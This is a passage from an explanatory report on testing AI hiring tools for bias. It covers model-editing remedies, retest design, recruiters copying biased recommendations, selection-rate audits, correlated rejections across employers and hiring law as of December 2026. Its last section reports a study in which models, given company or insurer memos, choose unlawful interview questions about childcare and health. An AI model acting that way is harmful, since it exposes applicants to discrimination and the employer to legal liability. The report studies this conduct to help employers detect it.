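| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.1 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.5 points |

The edit closed the gap differently in different models. In Mistral, Black candidates lost about 13 points and white candidates' results hardly changed. In Gemma 3 12B, both groups gained, and white candidates gained more. These results may be equally good for someone who cares only about equal treatment, but not for applicants. The edit can also make a model less selective. When Karvonen and Marks combined details from General Motors with the instruction to pass only the top 10%, Gemma 3 12B passed 59% of candidates before the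 edit and 74% after it.

The limit of 2.4 points applies to averages over the four instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. Under single instructions, the remaining gap was sometimes larger, reaching 5.4 points in favour of women in Gemma 3 12B. Each single-instruction figure is based on only about 220 pairs, so some of the variation is chance. But an employer uses one prompt and can't rely on the average of four.

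The edit also worked on a cue that the researchers hadn't used to build it. They removed the names and added a line about an alumni network at Howard, Morehouse, Georgetown or Emory. The first two are historically Black institutions, and most students at the other two are not Black. Mistral and Gemma 3 12B both favoured the historically Black institutions by 7.6 points on average. After the edit, they favoured the other two by 1.0 and 2.2 points. The colleges also differ in prestige, but an edit built from names would be unlikely to affect a preference based on prestige alone.

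Changing the model's internal numbers is the most effective remedy in these studies for bias from information that survives redaction, but it is also the hardest to use. It requires someone with the skill to make the changes and access to those numbers, which companies that sell models online don't normally give their customers. Karvonen and Marks built directions only for gender (men and women) and race (Black and white people), so an employer worried about age, religion or disability would need to find and test new ones.

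### How to retest

A remedy can pass the test that its designers used and fail on the next job. The retest should therefore differ from the original test in the ways that real applications will. An employer that has removed names from nursing applications, for example, could proceed as follows:

1. **Use new names.** If the remedy leaves names in place, test it with names that played no part in choosing it, at least a dozen for each group. If it removes names, include some that the software may miss, such as a name in an email address or a reference.
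2. **Use new roles.** Add jobs that the original test didn't cover, including some held mostly by men and some held mostly by women, and report each separately.
3. **Add indirect cues.** Give matched profiles different languages, colleges or voluntary work, since these reach the model even when names don't.
4. **Use the real context.** Include the actual advertisement, the company description, the number of places and the answer format. Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend testing each advertisement in this way before publishing it.
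5. **Check that better candidates still win.** Remove one required qualification from one of two equal candidates and see whether the model picks the other.
6. **Compare the results with blind answers.** Run each profile without any cue, to see whether the remedy has changed who passes overall.

The fifth step detects remedies that close the gap only by making the model pass everyone or call every pair a tie. Castleman and colleagues found that even without a remedy, models differ widely in how often they pick the stronger candidate. When candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 50% or 59%. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average when the researchers switched from generated résumés to anonymised real ones, so a test with tidy, invented résumés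 will probably overestimate accuracy.

The employer should run this check twice, once with the stronger CV belonging to a woman and once with it belonging to a man. If the model picks the stronger candidate 95% of the time when she is a woman and 85% when he is a man, it still favours women. Castleman and colleagues found little difference of this kind when one candidate was better, but the same models favoured some groups when candidates were equal. A retest therefore needs pairs of equal candidates as well as pairs in which one is stronger.

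As in the original test, the employer should set the largest tolerable gap beforehand. The remedy passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. For pass-or-fail decisions with a true gap near zero, the number of matched pairs needed for an interval of $m$ either side is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, d}{m^2},$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs in which changing the cue changes the answer. If that happens in 10% of pairs, an interval of 2 points either side takes about 960 pairs. An employer who will tolerate a gap of 3 points can then accept the remedy only if the measured gap is 1 point or less. The calculation assumes independent pairs, so a test that reuses the same few résumés needs more.

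If the retest shows a gap between groups, the employer can change one part of the context at a time to find the cause. If the gap appears only when the prompt includes the company description, leaving the description out may remove the gap, and this is easier than editing the model. The employer then needs to retest with the shorter prompt.

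## Testing the hiring process in which the model is used

A test with invented candidates shows whether a cue changes a model's output. How much such a change harms real applicants also depends on who applies, what recruiters do with the output and how many other employers use a similar model.

Suppose matched pairs show that a model passes 50% of men and 46% of women with the same CVs. Recruiters then interview 60% of the candidates the model passes and 10% of those it rejects. Men have a 35% chance of an interview and women a 33% chance, so half of the 4-point gap survives:

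$$\text{gap in interviews} = \text{gap in passes} \times \big[P(\text{interview} \mid \text{passed}) - P(\text{interview} \mid \text{rejected})\big].$$

This assumes that recruiters treat men and women alike once they have the model's output. Recruiters with their own preference could widen the gap or close it. The 4 points may also not apply to real applicants, because a name can change the result only for people near the cut-off, and the invented candidates may have been closer to it than real applicants are.

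### Whether recruiters correct the model

Many employers rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the men were white, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

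The tasks covered 16 occupations, eight high-status ones, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper. Participants first chose candidates without help, then saw recommendations that the researchers had invented but presented as coming from an AI tool. Some recommendations were balanced, and some were only for candidates from one group. Others had a moderate bias, which the researchers based on how strongly three embedding models had favoured white candidates in a simulation. The table shows how often participants picked both white candidates and only one of the other two.

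| Share of recommendations for white candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations shown | 49% | 41% |
| 0% | 9% | 14% |
| About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 49% | 54% |
| About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |

People reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly and resisted an extreme bias only slightly. The 90% in the last row means each white candidate had a 95% chance of selection, compared with 55% for each of the others.

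All four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants who followed the recommendations didn't end up with a worse candidate. We can't tell whether they would also have accepted a recommendation for a clearly worse one, because the supposed tool never recommended the unqualified man. The researchers discarded 15% of the choices because participants had picked him anyway, which suggests that some were reading in a hurry.

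Participants made fewer stereotyped choices when they took an implicit association test about race and status before choosing. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates rose by about 13 percentage points. This is weak evidence for a remedy. The order of the two tasks had a significant effect overall, but no single comparison was significant, and participants' scores on the association test did not predict their choices. Wilson and colleagues also report no significant change in how closely participants followed the recommendations.

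Asking reviewers how much they rely on a tool is a poor way to check its influence. Some participants said that the recommendations were not important to them. These participants changed their choices by only 4 points on average when extreme recommendations matched the usual stereotype, favouring white men for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones, but by 49 points when the recommendations reversed it. They may have recognised the usual bias but not the reversed one, which was less familiar.

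Professional recruiters in Denmark corrected some of an algorithm's bias. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at the job portal Jobindex, where recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 20 people per vacancy. The search results hide candidates' names, photographs and gender. An algorithm first suggests 100 candidates by matching the text of their CVs to the job advertisement, and the recruiter can use or skip this list.

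The researchers calculated the ratio of women's chance of being contacted to men's. Contacting the algorithm's top candidates automatically would have given a ratio of 0.70. The ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the algorithm's list and 0.85 for those who used it. Among recruiters who used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for the candidates they contacted from it and 0.88 for those they then found through their own searches.

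Using the list may not have made the recruiters fairer, since they decided for themselves when to use it. The algorithm's own top candidates were slightly more balanced for those vacancies (0.71), so the vacancies probably differed. The ratio also compares contacts with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so it depends on which jobs employers advertise. But men still had the advantage in 85% of the 87 job categories when Kaya and Bogers looked at each one separately. Proxies in the CVs or differences in experience could explain this.

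The Danish recruiters could look for alternatives, while the American participants had to choose from five people in four minutes. An employer can find out which result its own process resembles by giving its recruiters invented CVs and randomly varying whether they see a recommendation and which candidate it favours. Some recommendations should favour the weaker candidate, to test whether recruiters notice.

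### Counting real outcomes position by position

Once a system is in use, the employer can compare the selection rates of real applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, did this with 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 by tools from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a separate model for each role scored how closely their play resembled that of the employer's current staff. Because these tools were not language models, the study does not show which groups a language model favours, but its method of counting applies to any screening tool.

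Taken together, the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted an adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, using

$$z = \frac{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{high}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{low}}}\right)}},$$

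where $s$ is a group's selection rate, $n$ its number of applicants and $\hat p$ the selection rate of both groups combined. A $z$ of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, before correction for the number of positions.

After that correction, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary, estimates that equal recommendation rates in the affected positions would have moved another 40,000 applications from Black and Asian applicants to the next stage.

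The summary explains the difference between the two results by imagining a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With 100 applicants from each group for each job, the figures might look like this:

| Position | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
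| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each position fails the four-fifths rule, against a different group, yet the total looks perfectly fair.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither position. Suppose the warehouse passes 60% of each group and the finance department passes 20% of each. If 100 Black applicants apply to the warehouse and 300 to finance, while 300 white applicants apply to the warehouse and 100 to finance, the pooled pass rates are 30% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.6.

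Looking at positions separately leaves fewer applicants in each comparison. With 50 applicants per group, pass rates of 60% and 45% give a ratio of 0.75 but a $z$ of only 1.5, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 100 per group, $z$ rises to 2.1. An employer with few applicants per vacancy can combine rounds of hiring for the same job, as long as the model and the instructions stayed the same.

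About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not report their race, and the researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. They also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. A gap in selection rates between racial groups for a position is therefore a reason to test it with matched pairs.

### When many employers use similar models

Candidates whom one model disfavours can lose out at every employer that uses it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends this concern to employers whose tools only share a component. If $k$ employers decide independently and employer $j$ rejects a share $r_j$ of applicants, the share whom all of them reject is

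$$P(\text{rejected by all}) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_k.$$

The pymetrics tools rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all four, but the actual figure was 10%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and still found more people rejected from every position than independent decisions would produce. One cause is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could hurt their applications to several employers.

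The researchers contrast this with Kline and colleagues' large correspondence audit, in which applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as they would be if employers decided independently. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor, because the audit's invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in quality. Every employer may reject someone with few relevant skills, even if each has its own recruiters.

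To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when the simulated applications went only to jobs that attracted similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. It would have taken 10 if rejections had been independent.

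Bone and colleagues looked for the same problem in the base and post-trained versions of ten open-weight language models from ten developers. For each of 76 occupations, the models had to choose between two invented profiles. The researchers varied one profile's name and graduation date to suggest race, sex and age, and showed each pair in both orders. They called a profile systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked it less than half the time.

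The base models excluded 5.6% of profiles and the post-trained models 17.3%. If each model independently disfavoured half of the profiles, about 1% would be excluded. If all ten always agreed, about half would be, because someone has to lose every forced choice. The 17.3% therefore measures how much the models agree, not the share of real applicants who would find no employer.

Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, which employers generally want. With demographic differences averaged out, the correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.38 on average with post-training, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09.

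Older candidates fared worst. At least nine of the ten post-trained models disfavoured 20.1% of profiles with an older candidate, compared with 14.5% of those with a younger one. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training, and the average shift was 3.6 percentage points. In Olmo, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, this shift appeared mainly during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Olmo's judgement of qualifications also improved most during this stage.

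Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, exclusion ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% in the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% in the post-trained ones. Whether post-training made exclusion more unequal depends on the measure, because the gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, while the ratio between their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

The age result also has the confound described earlier. Only the graduation date signalled age, so an older candidate typically had about 20 more years to build the same career.

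An employer can't see whom its competitors reject, but it can run the same test CVs through several models. To check whether the models' rejections are correlated, it can compare the share of CVs that all of them reject with the product of their individual rejection rates. Bone and colleagues argue that regulators should measure such correlations across firms, since auditing each model alone can't reveal them.

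### What the law requires as of December 2026

US federal law prohibits discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program makes the decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes cover age and disability. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) explain in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that if a selection step has an adverse impact, the employer must show that the step is job-related and necessary for the business. They point out that these laws assume an employer controls its own hiring, though an employer that buys a tool often can't inspect it. The case against Workday may clarify how much liability a supplier shares with the employer.

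Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in 2025, put liability for disparate impact under scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on employment law remained unclear. The order concerns disparate impact, so it does not protect an employer whose model reacts to an applicant's race or sex, which is disparate treatment.

New York City's Local Law 144 goes further and requires a test. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated hiring tool have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law places no duties on vendors, who can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. The others may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tool.

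An audit that satisfies Local Law 144 may also miss disparities that would show up if each position were counted separately. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from many employers, and its worked example appears to merge all of the data before calculating the ratios. In the warehouse and finance example, merging the data would produce a ratio of 1.00.

The EU's AI Act classes software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Suppliers of such tools will have to use representative data, document it, manage risks and pass a conformity assessment. Employers will have to ensure human oversight, monitor outcomes and tell applicants that AI is screening them.

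These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and some guides still give that date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, changed the timetable. National Law Review gives the new date for employment tools as 2 December 2027. The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces has applied since February 2025 and may already rule out some tools that analyse video interviews. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendment also allows more processing of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Comparing selection rates by ethnicity, for example, requires knowing applicants' ethnicity.

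### Company instructions that conflict with the law

A model that behaves well in a neutral test may still break the law when the employer's documents encourage it to. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) had 18 models prepare for job interviews by choosing 25 questions from a list of 200. The researchers classed 50 of the questions as unlawful under US federal law, including "What are your childcare arrangements?" A model choosing at random would pick an unlawful question 25% of the time.

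When the models had only information about the job, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's choices. The researchers then added one of four memos. The two most harmful were a company policy that listed personal matters to assess and an insurer's demand that candidates have no pre-existing conditions. The policy memo raised the share of unlawful questions chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested with its reasoning suppressed, from zero to 63%, or about 16 of the 25.

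Newer models were often less affected by the memos. With the insurance memo, unlawful questions made up 41.7% of GPT-4o-mini's choices, 28.6% of GPT-4.1-mini's, 2.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 0.6% of GPT-5.4's. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero throughout. But a model's results without a memo did not reliably predict how it would respond to one, so an employer still needs to run this test even if the model did well on the basic task.

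Human resources professionals also chose unlawful questions more often with the policy memo (11.6% of their choices) than with only the job's duties (1.2%). Nine of the 18 models did worse than 11.6%. The professionals' averages come from groups of about 40 people.

An instruction that named the relevant laws reduced violations by both the professionals and the models, but did not eliminate them. It cut the professionals' violation rate under the policy memo to 1.9%, and the typical model's by about 11 percentage points. Including the full legal text made almost no further difference, which suggests that the models had already learned the rules but needed prompting to apply them.

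These percentages make the line between lawful and unlawful questions look sharper than it is. Nine American lawyers checked the list, and the three assigned to each unlawful question were unanimous on only 32 of the 50. Some of the disagreement was about whether asking a question is itself a violation or only evidence of intent to discriminate.

Nghiem and colleagues' results are not evidence of implicit bias, because the models did not choose between candidates and the memos asked openly for personal information. But they show another way bias can enter the hiring process. A question about childcare or health can elicit a cue that was not in the CV, and that cue may then influence the recruiter or model that scores the interview. An employer that uses a model for both the questions and the scoring should therefore test the two together, with its actual policy documents in the prompt, and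 check what personal information the questions elicit before checking how the model scores the answers.
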